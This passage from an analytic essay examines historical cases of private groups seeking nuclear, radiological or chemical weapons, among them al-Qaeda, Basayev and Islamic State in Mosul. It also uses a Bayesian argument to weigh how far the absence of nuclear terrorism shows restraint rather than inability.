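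RAND points out that this is how governments talk about nuclear weapons. Taken at face value, bin Laden's statements show that he wanted a bomb, but they are much weaker evidence of whether he would have set one off unprovoked. However, he had also called it the duty of every Muslim to struggle for America's annihilation. The 9/11 Commission reported that American officials had heard in 1998 that his associates thought he was intent on a "Hiroshima". He had an obvious reason to bluff in November 2001, so his statement then is poor evidence of what he had or what he would have done with it.

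Al-Qaeda had a safe base for most of the decade, first in Sudan and then in Afghanistan, and RAND thought the group might have had hundreds of millions of dollars. The 9/11 Commission described more modest finances, citing a Central Intelligence Agency estimate that al-Qaeda spent about $30 million a year before the attacks. That was still a large budget for a terrorist group, but it had to cover training camps, salaries and payments to Afghanistan's Taliban rulers.

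Al-Qaeda's first known attempt was in Sudan. Jamal al-Fadl, a former member, testified in an American court in 2001 that the group had been ready to pay $1.5 million for uranium in 1993, but he did not know whether the deal went through. In this period swindlers seem to have cheated bin Laden's buyers several times, once with low-grade reactor fuel and apparently also with "red mercury", a supposed nuclear material then sold by con men. RAND quotes the explanation that the buyers were easy to cheat because they "weren't physicists". Al-Qaeda's experience fits Matthew Bunn's point that buyers and sellers of stolen material cannot trust each other.

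In Afghanistan the effort became more organised. Bunn (2021) writes that the nuclear programme reported directly to Ayman al-Zawahiri, bin Laden's deputy, and got as far as what he calls crude but sensible tests of conventional explosives in the desert. A few weeks before September 11, bin Laden and Zawahiri met two senior Pakistani nuclear scientists. One of them, Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, had spent 38 years in Pakistan's civilian programme. Bin Laden told him that an Uzbek militant group had supplied some radioactive material, and Mahmood reportedly replied that it was no use for a nuclear weapon.

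RAND thinks Mahmood probably did not have the specialised knowledge to build a bomb. He could still have told al-Qaeda what it would need, or introduced it to colleagues who knew more, and RAND notes that teams, not single scientists, have led every successful weapons programme. There was very little time to carry out anything the two men might have arranged, because the American invasion that autumn drove al-Qaeda out of its camps and put American investigators on the trail of the Pakistani scientists.

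### How serious was it?

The invasion also let outsiders examine al-Qaeda's papers. David Albright, the head of the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, studied a design that journalists had found in Kabul and judged that it would not have worked as an atomic bomb. According to RAND, other papers suggested somewhat better knowledge but contained elementary mistakes, and searchers found no weapon and no nuclear material for one. Al-Qaeda may have destroyed or removed its most important documents before it fled, so it may have known more than the papers show.

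The 9/11 Commission concluded in 2004 that al-Qaeda had been trying to acquire or make nuclear weapons for at least ten years. The Silberman-Robb Commission, which reviewed American intelligence on weapons of mass destruction in 2005, reported that analysts thought al-Qaeda could make at least a crude nuclear device if it could get fissile material. But nobody has shown that al-Qaeda ever had enough fissile material for a bomb, or came close to getting it.

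John Mueller thinks the same evidence shows idle interest. He cites records on a computer captured in Kabul, which show that Zawahiri and his colleagues had set aside $2,000 to $4,000 to start work on chemical and biological weapons. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the September 11 attacks, reportedly told interrogators that al-Qaeda's work on an atomic bomb never went beyond searching the internet. Leonard Weiss is also cautious, writing in *Fear and Nuclear Terrorism* that bin Laden "reportedly" expressed an interest. He thinks talk of nuclear terrorism draws attention away from nuclear war between states, which would do far more damage.

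Mohammed's statement is hard to reconcile with explosives tests in the desert, and he had strong reason to understate the programme to his captors. He may also have known little about it if it reported to Zawahiri. The small budget is stronger evidence, but it was for chemical and biological weapons. The sum al-Fadl mentioned is about three times the $400,000 to $500,000 that the 9/11 Commission estimated the September 11 plot cost. If his testimony is right, al-Qaeda was willing to spend heavily on nuclear material when someone seemed to be offering it. But no public evidence shows that it ever spent that much on the people and equipment for a long project.

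Bunn and the sceptics disagree more about how much further al-Qaeda might have gone than about how far it got. On both accounts, it had no bomb because it could not get one. It lacked the material and was only beginning to look for people with the right skills. The sceptics are probably right that the programme was small, but its size is weak evidence that al-Qaeda did not care. Al-Qaeda kept being swindled and could not find a physicist, so it would have had little to spend money on even if it wanted a bomb.

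### Radioactive material that nobody scattered

Two groups had, or could easily have obtained, radioactive material that could contaminate a place but not fuel a nuclear bomb, and neither scattered it.

In the autumn of 1995 Chechnya was fighting to separate from Russia. The Federation of American Scientists records that Russia's interior minister suspected the Chechen commander Shamil Basayev of taking radioactive material from a hospital in the southern Russian town of Budyonnovsk. In early November Basayev claimed that his men had planted several containers of radioactive material, attached to explosives, inside Russia. On 23 November a crew from the Russian television channel NTV, following his directions, dug up a package containing caesium-137 in Izmailovsky Park in Moscow.

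The Los Angeles Times' *Chechen's Fear Tactics Strike at Russia's Heart* (1995) called the episode an act of psychological warfare. Officials sent three teams to the park and checked the city for radiation, while assuring the public that passers-by had been in no danger. The Independent reported radiation at least 30 times the normal background level. According to Frontline's *Izmailovsky Park*, the CIA thought the package probably held only a small amount of caesium. The Associated Press' *Radioactive Material Uncovered In Moscow Park* reported that Basayev told NTV the Kremlin should treat it as his contribution to "disarmament".

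Basayev clearly knew what he had, and he chose to announce it when he could have tried to scatter it. He was willing to kill civilians. That June he had led the raid on Budyonnovsk, in which more than a hundred people died. He seems to have thought that a frightening broadcast would serve him better than a weak attack, but he had very little material, and nobody ever confirmed that the other containers existed. The case therefore shows a private group preferring a threat to an attack that would probably have hurt few people, and it is a poor guide to what Basayev would have done with a weapon that could kill thousands.

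The other case is from Mosul, a large city in northern Iraq. Islamic State, the militant group that then controlled much of Iraq and Syria, captured it in June 2014 and held it for about three years. Two medical centres in the city had machines for treating cancer with cobalt-60, which is far more radioactive than what Basayev's men had buried. *How ISIS Nearly Stumbled on the Ingredients for a 'Dirty Bomb'* (Warrick and Morris, 2017) reports that the cobalt was in a locked storage room on a college campus when the city fell, and that Islamic State never used it.

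Western intelligence agencies had known of at least one such machine, according to Warrick and Morris's report, reprinted in the Valley News. Albright's Institute for Science and International Security began its own investigation in 2015, and said in *Cobalt 60 Sources in Mosul* (2017) that it could not know whether Islamic State was aware of the cobalt. The Independent concluded that the group had either been unaware of it or unable to use it. It is plausible that the group was unable to use it, because the material is dangerous to handle without the right equipment and training.

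Islamic State may not have known about the cobalt in Mosul's stored cancer-treatment machines. That would be surprising, because the group governed the city and had access to the university's laboratories and staff. But machines in storage are easy to overlook, and the doctors who knew about them had no reason to mention them. There is no evidence that anyone in Islamic State discussed the cobalt and rejected it, so deliberate restraint is the least supported explanation, although the case is sometimes cited as an example of it.

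### Islamic State's chemical weapons

Islamic State's use of chemical weapons makes it even less likely that restraint explains why the cobalt went unused. The group set up laboratories in and around Mosul University and produced mustard gas, which it used at least twice in Syria. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Rare interview with captured scientist raises alarm over Islamic State chemical weapons* describes a Washington Post interview with a man called Afari. He had worked for the government in Mosul before Islamic State took the city and ordered him to organise supplies for the programme. Afari said the aim was mainly to create horror and damage the morale of opposing troops. He did not believe the weapons were ever very dangerous.

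Radioactive material is also obviously useful to someone who wants to create horror. Islamic State was ready to use one forbidden weapon for that purpose, so it is unlikely to have avoided another on principle. It might have had practical objections, since contaminating a city it ruled would have made no sense and moving the cobalt to a distant target would have been risky. But these objections would also matter only if the group knew what was in the storage room.

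Because it held territory, Islamic State could take over a university and give orders to its staff, whereas Aum had to hide its laboratories from the police. Even so, Islamic State's chemical weapons were of poor quality, and there is no sign that it made any progress towards a nuclear weapon.

### What the incident databases count

Case studies cover only a few famous groups, but researchers at START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, have tried to record every known incident in which a private actor with an ideological motive sought, plotted to use or used chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Binder (2025) reports in *Foundational Datasets* that their main database holds 593 events between 1990 and 2024, including 284 attacks or attempted attacks.

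More than three quarters of the events involved chemicals. About 18, or 3 per cent, involved attempts to acquire nuclear materials. Over 35 years, the attacks are known to have killed 546 people and injured at least 5,845, though some have no usable casualty figures. By comparison, the September 11 hijackers used knives and airliners to kill nearly 3,000 people in one morning.

These figures do not show how many groups have sought such weapons, because START counts events and, in a second database, 541 individuals, but does not record groups as separate actors. The number of groups must be far smaller than 593, since one group can account for many events. China, for example, reported 22 events by a single group in 1998, nearly all the events it reported in the whole period. Aum produced most of the surge in attacks in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq produced another surge in 2007,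 and Islamic State produced a third between 2014 and 2017.

The number of events per year has been falling, with some interruptions, since about 2000, and no year since 2017 has had more than ten. *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) introduced an earlier version of the database, which held 517 events up to 2017. The database has since grown by 76 events, some of which are probably older incidents, because the researchers also searched back to 2000 for ones they had missed. Such delays in finding incidents make the counts for the most recent years a little too low.

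START relies entirely on public sources, so the database is most complete for countries with open courts and newspapers. The United States accounts for 21 per cent of all events and about a third of the individuals, which Binder attributes mainly to the openness of its justice system. Arrests that a state keeps secret are missing from the database. The researchers could find the level of education for only 148 of the people they identified, which makes it hard to judge how much skill the plotters had.

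The main database also leaves out most attacks by ordinary criminals. Binder found twelve individuals whose plots each killed at least five people and together killed 203 people in total. All twelve had a criminal motive, and only one was known to have an advanced education. Looking only at terrorists therefore gives a misleading picture of which private actors are willing to poison a large number of people.

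The most serious gap in the evidence for the argument from non-use concerns plots that people gave up. The database has 32 of these, and in twelve the plotters went on to plan a conventional attack. In 2017 an Islamic State cell in Sydney dropped a chemical plot to put a bomb on an aircraft, and when that failed it went back to chemicals until the police stopped it. Binder suspects that many other people who carried out successful conventional attacks had first considered a more exotic weapon. If so, their reasons for dropping the idea would be the best available evidence on whether difficulty or reluctance holds private groups back. But people who discuss such a weapon in private and decide against it rarely leave a trace in news reports or court records.

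## Reasons a capable group might not use a bomb

Most writers on nuclear terrorism assume that a private group with a nuclear bomb would explode it. As Ackerman noted in *The Non-State Dimension of Nuclear Command, Control and Communications* (2019), analysts have concentrated on whether a group could get a bomb, and have given little argument for what they expect to happen next. McIntosh and Storey (2018), in *Between acquisition and use*, challenged this "acquisition-use presumption". They argued that a group with a bomb would have more attractive options than an attack, that its internal politics would make a decision to attack unlikely, and that an attack would increase the threats to the group. A reply in the same journal, *Defending the "Acquisition-use presumption" in assessing the likelihood of nuclear terrorism* (2019), rejects all three arguments and defends the presumption as a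 valid basis for thinking about the risk.

The dispute over whether a group with a bomb would use it matters less for estimating the risk of an attack than for understanding motives. If half the groups that got a bomb held back, the chance of an attack would be half what it would be if all of them used it, and governments would still have to guard their fissile material just as carefully. But for the study of motives, a group that had a bomb and left it unused would be the clearest possible case of restraint. No such group is known, so arguments about what one would do rest on analogy and on guesses about how its members would reason.

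### The bomb as a source of influence

In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) expected the people who built a bomb to demand a say in its use. He compared them to the British Parliament, which in 1950 believed its partnership in developing the atomic bomb qualified it to advise President Truman about using it in Korea. Schelling thought that after weeks of argument the builders would prefer to threaten military targets, and to keep the bomb intact for as long as the threat worked. Even terrorists, he suggested, might find it more satisfying to hold off a major power than to kill a great many people.

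Schelling based this on what governments do. He said that for sixty years they had used nuclear weapons successfully only for influence. *Schelling on Who Will Have the Bomb?* reproduces a 1984 passage in which he had already described deterrence as passive terrorism on a grand scale, which we call blackmail when someone directs it at us. A private group that kept a bomb as a threat would be doing what nuclear states already do.

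Schelling was less sure of this than people who cite him sometimes suggest. In the lecture he said, "They will conclude – I hope they will conclude". According to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Prof Gives IOP Talk* (2007), he later said that al-Qaeda was unlikely to get a bomb, but that if it did, he would expect it to try to gain influence.

His argument works best for a group that starts building a bomb before deciding what to do with it. A group that has spent years and a fortune on the project has probably already decided, and people who disagreed may have left or never joined. The builders also probably would not have much say. The heads of Aum Shinrikyo's weapons projects were so eager to please Shoko Asahara that it is hard to imagine them overruling him about a bomb.

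Internal disagreement could still restrain a group. Jenkins (1979) suggested in *The Consequences of Nuclear Terrorism* that leaders planning mass murder would have to worry about betrayal if their members were sharply divided over it. This seems more realistic than a vote among the machinists, but fear of betrayal would also give leaders a reason to tell as few people as possible.

### Whether a threat would pay

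Schelling's builders would keep the bomb only if they expected to gain something by threatening to use it. Jenkins found it hard to say what they could gain. Threatening thousands of lives to free a handful of prisoners seemed out of proportion, and no government would agree to abolish itself. A group that wanted a change of policy would have to keep up the threat, because the government could reverse the policy once the group handed over the bomb. But a government has little reason to give in to a group that will still have the bomb afterwards.

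He also doubted that possession alone would bring most groups anything. The exception in 1979 was the Palestinians, who had a political organisation, a population behind them and international recognition, and might have used a bomb as insurance against being destroyed. Other groups would have to explode their bomb, or threaten to, to gain anything. This challenges Schelling's idea that a bomb would give its owners something like the status of a nation. A state with a bomb also has a territory, a government that others can negotiate with, and the expectation of lasting long enough to keep its promises.

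A group would first have to convince people that it had a bomb. Schelling expected it could do so without an explosion. In *Nuclear Terrorism and Rational Choice*, a doctoral thesis at King's College London, Ellingsen (2009) was less confident, because no private group has ever had a bomb and any evidence the group released might help investigators find it. Ellingsen cites the writer John McPhee, who suggested in 1974 that a group might need to make two bombs and explode one to be believed. If McPhee was right, even a group that wanted only influence would have to begin with a nuclear explosion.

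Governments would respond to a plausible nuclear threat without waiting for certainty. Ellingsen recalls that American officials took very seriously an unconfirmed report from one CIA agent, code-named Dragonfire, of a plot to explode a nuclear bomb in New York. A plausible threat would therefore prompt a huge search for the bomb, a risk that a group avoids by attacking without warning.

A simple calculation shows how much the risk of losing the bomb matters. Let *E* be the value of an explosion to the group and *C* the value of the concession it wants. The government gives in with probability *q*. If it refuses, there is a probability *s* that the group still has the bomb and explodes it. Leaving aside the chance that the bomb fails to work, a surprise attack is worth *E* to the group, and a threat is worth

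*qC* + (1 − *q*)*sE*

If the group cannot lose the bomb (*s* = 1), a threat is the better choice whenever the group values the concession more than the explosion, because it can still attack if the government refuses. If the government has a one-in-five chance of giving in and the group has an even chance of keeping its bomb through the search, the group must value the concession more than three times as much as the explosion for a threat to be the better choice.

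Ellingsen used game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others decide, to analyse a fuller version of this choice. He concluded that blackmail or deterrence is almost never the better option for terrorists with a bomb, and that a government should almost always respond to an explicit threat with force. The group in his analysis was partly militant and partly political, so it had something to gain from destruction. For a group that would gain nothing from an explosion, *E* is zero or negative and a threat always looks better than an attack. Ellingsen thinks a rational group of this kind would probably not have acquired a bomb. If it had, its threats would be less believable, because a government that understood the group would know it did not want to carry them out.

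### Keeping command of a single weapon

Bargaining with a bomb also requires leaders who can stop it from going off. Governments want their nuclear weapons always to work when leaders order an attack and never to go off otherwise. Ackerman explains that measures that help with one aim often make the other harder to achieve. Leaders can keep the decision to themselves, which he calls assertive control, or delegate it to people in the field. Terrorist groups can also give their operatives a fixed script and no way to ask for new orders. In a study of eight complex terrorist attacks, leaders kept control in four cases, delegated it in three and used a script in one.

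A group that wanted influence would need assertive control so that it could call off the attack if the government gave in. Ackerman thinks assertive control would suit a group with several well-hidden weapons and leaders who felt safe. He would expect a group with one weapon and leaders in danger to use delegation or a script instead. The first private group with a bomb would very likely be in that weaker position, because the world's intelligence services would be looking for it. Its leaders might prefer to bargain but still leave the decision to use the bomb to someone they could no longer reach.

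The target government would also struggle to decide whether to strike first. Ackerman imagines an American president who learns that a faction of the Pakistani Taliban has three nuclear weapons, and that an air strike could probably kill its leaders. The strike would trigger a nuclear attack if the leaders have told their operatives to attack when they die, but if they have not, waiting could waste the best chance to stop them. A group that wanted only to deter an attack on itself could therefore end up in a nuclear exchange that neither side had intended.

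Schelling raised the problem of custody in his Nobel lecture, saying that the United States had taken until 1961 to learn that its warheads needed exceptional protection against accidents, theft and unauthorised use. He did not discuss how a private group, with fewer people and no chance to practise, would learn this faster.

Ackerman takes nuclear hostage-taking seriously and thinks it most likely among groups that hope to have their own state, such as insurgents fighting for territory. But he believes most violent groups do not want a stable stand-off like the one between the superpowers. Of the seven motives he lists for wanting a nuclear weapon, only two fit Schelling's account: prestige and the power to deter or coerce a stronger enemy. The others include mass killing and bringing about the end of the world.

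### "A lot of people watching"

Brian Jenkins's best-known argument, from a 1977 speech, is that terrorists "want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead". They attack to get attention and spread alarm, and they can do both without killing thousands. This argument applies even to groups that never consider blackmail. Jenkins thought a well-publicised hoax could frighten people as much as a real bomb, with much less trouble and risk.

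In 1979 he supported this with the record of recent years. A bomb on a Cuban airliner killed 73 people in 1976, an explosion in a Beirut apartment building killed 121 in 1978, and a fire in an Iranian cinema killed more than 400 the same year. Such cases were rare, and nobody claimed responsibility for the fire. He took this as a hint that groups did not want to be seen as mass murderers. He thought technical difficulty could not fully explain the rarity. A group that killed on a large scale risked disgusting its own supporters and giving the government public backing for a crackdown. The groups with enough money, expertise and organisation for a very large attack were also the most likely to consider these risks.

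Jenkins recognised exceptions even then. Terrorists with "millennial visions" and few supporters in this world might ignore political calculations. A group might also be brutalised by a long campaign, want revenge, or see its enemies as less than human. Terrorists facing defeat might destroy what they could not have. His model for this was the last attacks, in 1962, of the Secret Army Organisation, the French settlers' group that fought against Algerian independence. He also thought terrorists who acquired a nuclear capability with no particular purpose in mind "would be likely to find a use". Schelling imagined similar terrorists but expected them to find reasons not to explode the bomb.

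After Aum's gas attack and September 11, many people thought the exceptions had become the rule. Hansell and Potter write that it became conventional wisdom that at least some terrorist organisations wanted nuclear explosives to inflict massive punishment. Morgan (2011), in *Non-State Actors, Nuclear Next Use, and Deterrence*, described a shift from doing enough harm for a psychological and political effect to doing as much as possible. Ellingsen lists Jenkins himself, for a 2006 essay, among the analysts who had come to question the maxim.

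Jenkins's maxim may still describe most terrorists. Ackerman thinks the vast majority of violent groups have no motive to acquire nuclear weapons, because they can get what they want with much less destruction. But the maxim described typical terrorist behavior, and a nuclear attack would require only one atypical group. Jenkins's remark about the most capable groups was potentially more reassuring, since it implied that the exceptional groups would also be incompetent. Al-Qaeda weakened that reassurance on September 11 by carrying out a carefully planned operation intended to kill thousands of people.

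### Supporters and homelands

If political calculation restrains terrorists, some kinds of group should be more restrained than others. Frost (2005), in *Would Terrorists Go Nuclear?*, ranked groups by their willingness to use a nuclear weapon, leaving aside whether they could get one. He put wealthy religious cults such as Aum first, because neither law nor ordinary morality would hold them back and nobody could deter them. Next came religious organisations that work across borders, above all al-Qaeda, which claims a divine mandate, has no fixed homeland and has a small, scattered following. He thought nationalist and separatist groups were the least likely to use a bomb, because an enemy could retaliate against their homelands and their own people might turn against them. He called right-wing and single-issue groups "wild cards".

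The ranking fits what Jenkins and Ackerman expected of groups with territorial ambitions, although these groups might also have the most to gain from a nuclear threat. Jenkins noted another possible exception in the Irish Republican Army (IRA), which had a homeland and many supporters but thought of itself as an army and seldom took hostages. He thought a group like that might destroy an important military target without trying to bargain.

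People also disagree about how much al-Qaeda and similar groups fear losing support. Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center, suspected that even extremists have to pay attention to norms, since catastrophic damage could alienate the people they claim to champion. In Arms Control Wonk's *Are We Winning or Losing? (Continued)* (2012), he wrote that Osama bin Laden seemed to have accepted a version of this argument late in life. But Krepon was not convinced himself, because most of the violence in Pakistan, Afghanistan and Iraq was by Muslims against Muslims, and it continued even though it probably cost the extremists followers.

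In a 2005 paper that Ellingsen discusses at length, Lewis Dunn considered whether al-Qaeda would use a nuclear bomb. A nuclear attack would suit its taste for spectacular destruction and its habit of finishing what it started. But it often spent a year or more planning an operation, so its leaders might think hard about the best use of a bomb. They wanted to unite the world's Muslims in a caliphate, and an attack that horrified most Muslims would not help them do that. The documents found in Afghanistan contained no indication of what al-Qaeda would have done with a bomb.

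Fear of retaliation restrains such groups even less. Morgan points out that they have few possessions to lose, may not fear death and may welcome reprisals, because these spread hatred of the enemy. He also doubts that governments could credibly threaten a nuclear response while upholding a norm against any use of nuclear weapons. He sees more promise in deterring the people who supply money, materials and transport. Dunn likewise thought that al-Qaeda's funders and organisers might respond to threats or have scruples, even if its core members did not. Deterring these people could stop a group from getting or delivering a bomb, but would do little about one already in place.

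### What "they did not want to" can mean

Saying that a group did not want to use a nuclear weapon could mean that it had no wish to kill on that scale. Or the group might have been glad to do it, but thought that it would take too much money or time, lose them supporters or provoke retaliation. Or it might have wanted to threaten people with the bomb and seen no point in exploding it. These explanations are easy to confuse because the attack does not happen in any of them. Jenkins's maxim mixes the first two to some extent. He wrote that killing many people was not an objective in itself for most terrorists, but most of his reasons were about the drawbacks for the terrorists.

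A group that had held back because of the expense might reconsider, as a government might, if these weapons became cheap and easy to make. Political reasons for restraint might last longer, since a massacre would be just as unpopular if the bomb were cheaper. But Jenkins thought that desperation or a long and brutal campaign could erode them, and a group that could make a weapon quickly and with few people might hope that nobody would trace the attack to it.

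A preference for threats would also be less reassuring than it is now, because more groups could make threats, some governments would refuse to give in, and each stand-off would risk the loss of control that Ackerman describes. In the calculation above, a group with several bombs loses less if a search finds one. With others left, it could even explode one as proof, as McPhee suggested.

A real unwillingness to kill so many people is the only reason that would be just as strong if costs fell. Schelling hoped that new owners of the bomb would share the taboo against using it, and he was encouraged that Soviet leaders had lost a war in Afghanistan without breaking it. Private groups might come to share it too. But the horror of nuclear weapons also makes them attractive to people who want to terrify. Bunn writes that the "history-changing power" of a mushroom cloud over a major city has appealed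 to terrorists before. Dunn thought that even bin Laden and his closest associates might have had moral qualms about killing so many people at once, including Muslims. Ellingsen considered this little more than informed speculation and advised governments not to base policy on it.

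## What non-use shows about motives

Nobody knows of a private group that built a nuclear bomb and decided not to use it, so the evidence for what such groups would do is that none has carried out a nuclear attack in more than eighty years. How much this shows about motive depends on how many groups could have carried one out.

### Schelling's principle

Thomas Schelling included this condition in his 1984 principle about governments, arguing that any government willing to use nuclear weapons would acquire them if it "could get them". *Schelling on Who Will Have the Bomb?* reproduces the passage, in which he argues that the most important inhibitions are those on using the weapons.

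The principle also works in reverse. If a government has no nuclear weapons, either it would not use them or it could not get them. Canada could probably have got them by the 1960s, so its lack of a bomb is evidence of what it wanted. If we didn't know whether a government could get nuclear weapons, we couldn't infer its motives from its not having them, because it might be eager to use them but have no fissile material.

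The principle is most reliable when "would use" means a settled decision. Canada might have used a bomb in a desperate war without thinking one worth building. This weakness matters more for private groups, but it helps to ignore it at first and consider what non-use would show if every willing group tried to get a weapon.

### How much an absence of attacks can show

Let *w* be the probability, before anyone looks at the record, that a particular group is willing to use a bomb. Let *s* be the probability that a willing group succeeds in getting one and using it. An unwilling group never attacks, and a willing one fails to attack with probability 1 − *s*. The probability of no attack is therefore

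(1 − *w*) + *w*(1 − *s*) = 1 − *ws*

Willing groups that failed account for *w*(1 − *s*) of this. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the probability that a group is willing, given that it has not attacked, is

*w*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ws*)

Suppose an observer starts by giving a group a 10 per cent chance of being willing to attack. The absence of an attack lowers this estimate to 9.9 per cent if a willing group had a 1 per cent chance of success, and to 1.1 per cent if it had a 90 per cent chance. The likelihood ratio is 1/(1 − *s*), where *s* is a willing group's chance of success, so an unwilling group is only 1.01 times as likely as a willing one to have made no attack in the first case, and ten times as likely in the second.

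The difference is starker across many groups. The table assumes 100 independent groups, each with a 10 per cent chance of being willing.

| Chance that a willing group succeeds | Chance that a group is willing, after no attack | Chance of no attack by any of the 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9% | About 90% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 37% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 1.1% | Under 0.01% |

In the last row, an observer who saw no attack would have to give up the assumption that one group in ten is willing, because the chance of no attack reaches even one in twenty only if the share is about 3 per cent or less. If success is as unlikely as in the first row, though, all 100 groups could be willing and there would still be a 37 per cent chance of no attack.

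The probability of no attack depends only on the product of *w* and *s*, so counting attacks cannot separate the two. One observer might be sure that one group in ten is willing, but unsure whether a willing group's chance of success is 1 per cent or 90 per cent. After 100 groups and no attack, this observer will be almost certain that it is 1 per cent. A second observer might be sure that the chance of success is 90 per cent, but unsure whether one group in ten is willing or one in a thousand. The same evidence will make this observer almost certain that it is one in a thousand. Both have reasoned correctly, but they disagree because they started with different assumptions.

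Real groups are also not independent, since they face the same guards and learn from one another's failures. It matters which groups are counted, too, because non-use by thousands of small gangs with no chance of getting a bomb adds nothing to the evidence about motive.

A better test would be a sudden rise in what private groups could do. If their chances of getting a weapon jumped and still nobody attacked, that would be good evidence that few were willing. The collapse of the Soviet Union looked like such a test, but the chances probably rose much less than Dick Cheney, then the American defence secretary, feared. He said in December 1991 that even if the Soviets kept control of 99 per cent of their arsenal, they could lose as many as 250 weapons. Graham Allison writes that 22,000 tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for battlefield use, were scattered across fourteen of the fifteen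 new states, but that all of them went back to Russia and were secure there. Aum Shinrikyo, which had plenty of money and looked for a warhead in Russia in those years, did not get one.

### Foiled and hidden attempts

In the calculation, a group that tried and failed counts the same as one that never had a chance, because *s* covers everything that can go wrong, including police intervention. Good prevention therefore makes non-use less informative about motive. Allison asks whether the United States has avoided a nuclear attack since 2001 through luck or by making one less likely. He gives much of the credit to the campaign that killed or captured most of al-Qaeda's leaders and forced the rest to spend most of their time trying to survive. If he is right, the lack of an al-Qaeda bomb after 2001 is mainly evidence about the campaign.

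Nobody could hide a nuclear explosion in a city, so the count of successful attacks is surely correct, but the count of attempts is much less certain. The police add to the evidence that someone was willing to attack when they announce that they have stopped a plot. If they keep it secret, or never notice a plot that collapses by itself, outsiders can mistake the lack of an attack for restraint.

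Ignorance can have the same effect. The Counter Extremism Project's *CBRN Terrorism* notes that Islamic State never touched the cobalt in Mosul. If its leaders did not know the cobalt was there, they could not have used it, and their leaving it alone is no evidence about what they wanted.

### Willing groups that choose something easier

A group might be glad to use a bomb if someone handed it one and still never look for one, although Schelling's principle implies that every willing group will try to get one. A group that has rifles and explosives may reasonably decide not to try. *Fear and Nuclear Terrorism* points out that the group would have to put aside some of its more immediate activities for an operation that no terrorist group has ever accomplished, with no guarantee that the device would work.

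To allow for this, *s* has to be the chance that a willing group tries, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds if it tries. Suppose the task is easy, so that 90 per cent of attempts succeed, but only one willing group in twenty tries. Then *s* is 4.5 per cent. The absence of an attack lowers the chance that a group is willing from 10 per cent to only 9.6 per cent, and 100 groups, each with a 10 per cent chance of being willing, would have a 64 per cent chance of making no successful attack.

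This is a serious problem for the argument from non-use because it remains even if Mueller is wrong and private groups have been able to build a bomb for decades. Non-use would then show little about whether these groups would use a bomb if they had one, unless most of those willing to use one would also have thought it worth the trouble of building. It would still show that few of them had decided to make the effort, which is reassuring for as long as the effort is large.

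Governments can encourage terrorists to choose conventional attacks by making a nuclear project less likely to succeed. Ellingsen found conditions under which this works in a model of a terrorist choosing between the two. A group steered in this way would still want a nuclear weapon as much as before.

A group that holds back only because it fears retaliation is correctly counted as unwilling in the calculation, since it would not use a bomb if it had one. But the low value of *w* then describes the group under that threat, so it would be a mistake to apply it to a weapon that the group could use anonymously.

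### Evidence of trying

A group does not have to be competent to try, so attempts are a more direct guide to motive than attacks. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 per cent of willing groups leave public evidence of a serious attempt to get a bomb, while 1 per cent of unwilling groups do, perhaps because they want prestige or something to bargain with. An observer who gave a group a 10 per cent chance of being willing should raise that to 77 per cent after learning of an attempt. If the group had only a 1 per cent chance of success, its later failure to attack would barely change that estimate.

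Non-use is therefore poor evidence about the motives of Aum and al-Qaeda. Their efforts to get a bomb are much stronger evidence that they might have used one, and the absence of a nuclear attack by either group does little to weaken that evidence.

The absence of an attempt is informative too, though less so. With the same figures, a group that left no sign of trying would have a 7.3 per cent chance of being willing, down from 10. That is a small change, but larger than the one that comes from the absence of an attack when success is very unlikely. (It would be smaller still if difficulty put most willing groups off trying.)

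The result depends heavily on how often groups seek a bomb without meaning to explode it. Schelling's builders, who want the status of a nuclear power, would be an example. If 10 per cent of groups unwilling to use a bomb would still try to get one, an attempt raises the chance that a group is willing to use it only to 25 per cent. An attempt is good evidence that a group wants a bomb, but weaker evidence that it would use one.

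Some signs that a group sought a nuclear weapon are also more convincing than others. Ellingsen gives little weight to al-Qaeda's declarations, because they take little effort to make and anyone who reads Western newspapers can see that the word "nuclear" frightens people. He thinks the group's meetings with Pakistani scientists and its reported efforts to buy uranium are stronger evidence. But he allows that its leaders might have been finding out what a nuclear project would involve before committing themselves to one. Allison calls it suggestive that Islamic State members involved in the 2015 attacks had surveillance footage of a Belgian nuclear research facility. But filming a building takes almost no effort, and the footage fits a plan for sabotage or kidnapping at least as well as a plan for a bomb.

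### The selection problem

Even if some private groups could have built a bomb and chose not to, they would be an unusual sample. Schelling wrote in 1984 that many recent dramatic terrorist acts were the work of individuals or small groups with "more passion than perseverance", who cared more about attention than results. He contrasted them with the disciplined organisation that building a bomb would require.

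Suppose two groups each have a 10 per cent chance of being willing to attack. One is patient and well organised, and would have an even chance of carrying out an attack if it was willing. The other is impulsive and would have no chance. If neither attacks, the chance that the patient group is willing falls to 5.3 per cent. The chance for the impulsive group stays at 10 per cent, because it could not have attacked even if it was willing. If somebody then invents a weapon that both groups can make, the record of non-use is mildly reassuring about the patient group but not about the impulsive one.

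Schelling's account gives another reason why restraint might not carry over to weapons that are easier to make. In the passage that *Schelling on nuclear terrorism* reproduces, the builders become cautious partly because the work keeps them together for months with little else to discuss. On this view, the project attracts a certain sort of person and also changes the people in it, while a weapon that one person could make in a week would do neither.

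Selection could also work in the opposite direction. A group that spends years and a fortune building a bomb may be more determined to use it than one that would never start. If such a group built a bomb and didn't use it, that would be encouraging evidence about everyone else, but no known group has got that far. Any groups that could have built a bomb but never began were probably the more cautious ones, so their restraint is poor evidence of what reckless people would do with something simpler.

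### Why experts' judgements go together

If the record is such a weak guide, specialists who have studied terrorists and bombs directly might seem a better one. Ellingsen placed about sixteen papers on a graph, with one axis for whether terrorists would use nuclear weapons and the other for whether they could. Most accepted both claims or doubted both. Only Michael May and John Parachini seemed to think that terrorists probably would if they could, and neither was very explicit about it.

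In *Would they?*, a post on the blog Arms Control Wonk, Acton (2008) called the graph slightly tongue in cheek but drew attention to its "reasonably strong correlation". He guessed that the correlation arises because terrorism experts who do not believe that terrorists want nuclear weapons select evidence that building them is hard, while technical experts who think building them is not so hard tend to assume that terrorists want to.

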